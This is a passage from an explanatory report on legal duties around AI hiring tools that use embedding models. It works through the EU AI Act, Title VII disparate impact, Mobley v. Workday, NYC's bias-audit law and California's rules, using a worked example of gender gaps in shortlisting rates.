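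But an embedding model returns vectors, not language, so it fails the second condition of the Commission's test however much compute was used to train it. The test is only indicative, and the AI Act's definition requires a model to be general and able to perform a wide range of tasks. A model used for search, classification and clustering could arguably meet that definition. Under the Commission's test, though, most embedding models are not general-purpose AI models, and their developers' main obligation is the written agreement under Article 25.

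Under Article 26, the employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authorities. Shortlisting women at 60% of the rate for men could well be such a reason, but the employer would notice the gap only if it compared shortlisting rates by gender.

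The Omnibus also widened the permission to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Article 10 had given this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal extended it to deployers and to developers of other AI systems and models, which would include embedding companies. The change matters less for gender, because EU data protection law doesn't class a person's sex as sensitive data. The law does class ethnic origin as sensitive, so the change mainly helps companies that want to check whether a correction for gender works equally well for women of different ethnic backgrounds.

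Existing equality law applies in the meantime. The EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of women and men prohibits neutral-looking hiring practices that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them objectively. The employer remains responsible even if its software causes the disadvantage.

### Title VII and less discriminatory alternatives

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits sex discrimination by employers with at least 15 staff. It covers disparate impact, which means that a practice can be unlawful without any intent to discriminate. The argument has three steps:

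1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. Here that would be the tool's ranking, with shortlisting rates of 15% and 25%.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt it.

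Debiasing research is most relevant to the third step. If scrubbing CVs narrows the gap without making the rankings worse, an applicant could present it as the alternative. The experiments on synthetic CVs would support that argument, but a court would want evidence about the employer's own tool and jobs.

Title VII also limits which repairs an employer can use. It prohibits adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of sex. If a court treated the CV ranking as such a test, the employer couldn't add points to women's scores to balance the shortlist. Scrubbing and concept erasure look safer because they apply the same operation to every CV and don't require the applicant's gender when the tool runs. Bryson's suggestion of choosing equal numbers of CVs from women and men would be much riskier in the United States.

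### Mobley v. Workday

Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, so a software vendor's liability depends on whether it fits one of those categories. *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, is the leading case. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. He alleged that its screening tools rejected him because of his race, age and disability.

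In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed his claim that it was the employers' agent. She found he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional hiring function to Workday, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. She distinguished this from office software such as a spreadsheet, which doesn't take over part of the decision. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminated.

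The same reasoning would probably cover the vendor in the example, whose ranking determines who reaches the shortlist, but it fits the embedding company poorly. The employer has delegated nothing to that company and may not know it exists. The vendor, not the embedding company, decides to rank people by their vectors. An embedding model isn't exactly comparable to a spreadsheet, though, because it contributes far more to the ranking.

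### Federal policy on disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 the president issued an executive order directing agencies to give enforcement low priority. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

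Neither step changed Title VII, because only Congress can amend a statute. Applicants can still sue, and courts must still apply the three-step argument. But applicants must now bring such cases without the agency's investigators and pay to find the cause of a gap in someone else's ranking software, which is expensive. The policy therefore makes private class actions and state law more important.

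### New York City's audit law

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using a covered automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For the women in the example, it is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60.

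The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so the employer can publish 0.60 and keep using the tool. The employer may not have to publish that number at all. When a tool only scores candidates and doesn't select them, the city's rules compare the shares of each group that score above the median. If 192 of the 400 women (48%) and 208 of the 400 men (52%) score above it, the impact ratio is 0.92. The published audit would look reassuring even though the tool's top results contained far fewer women than men.

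The duty falls on the employer, although the vendor can commission the audit and pool data from several customers. The company that supplies the embedding model has no duties. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the rules define narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give more weight to interviews can decide that the law doesn't apply.

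For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool doesn't have to publish anything, and outsiders can't see which tools an employer uses.

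Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants seldom know that software ranked them.

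### California

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's anti-discrimination law to automated decision systems, whether or not a person makes the final choice. They define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, such as screening applicants, even through software. This covers the vendor of a screening tool more explicitly than Title VII does, but the company that supplied the embedding model would be an agent only if supplying vectors counted as screening.

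The second set comes from privacy law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), it applies only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. The tool falls outside these rules if a recruiter understands the ranking, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. In Colorado, the presumption that the tool mattered would apply if the same recruiter looked at the ranking. California's privacy rules also exempt smaller businesses, whereas Colorado's act has no general size threshold.

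When the privacy rules do apply, the business must normally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human. A hiring tool is exempt from this requirement if the business uses it solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants to rely on the exemption therefore has a strong reason to test the tool.

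Employers have a more direct incentive to test under the employment regulations. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years. For the employer in the example, a WEAT score from the embedding company would be weak evidence, because it doesn't measure who reaches the shortlist. A comparison of women's and men's shortlisting rates would be much stronger evidence, but it would also record the 60% ratio, and the employer would then have to show how it responded.
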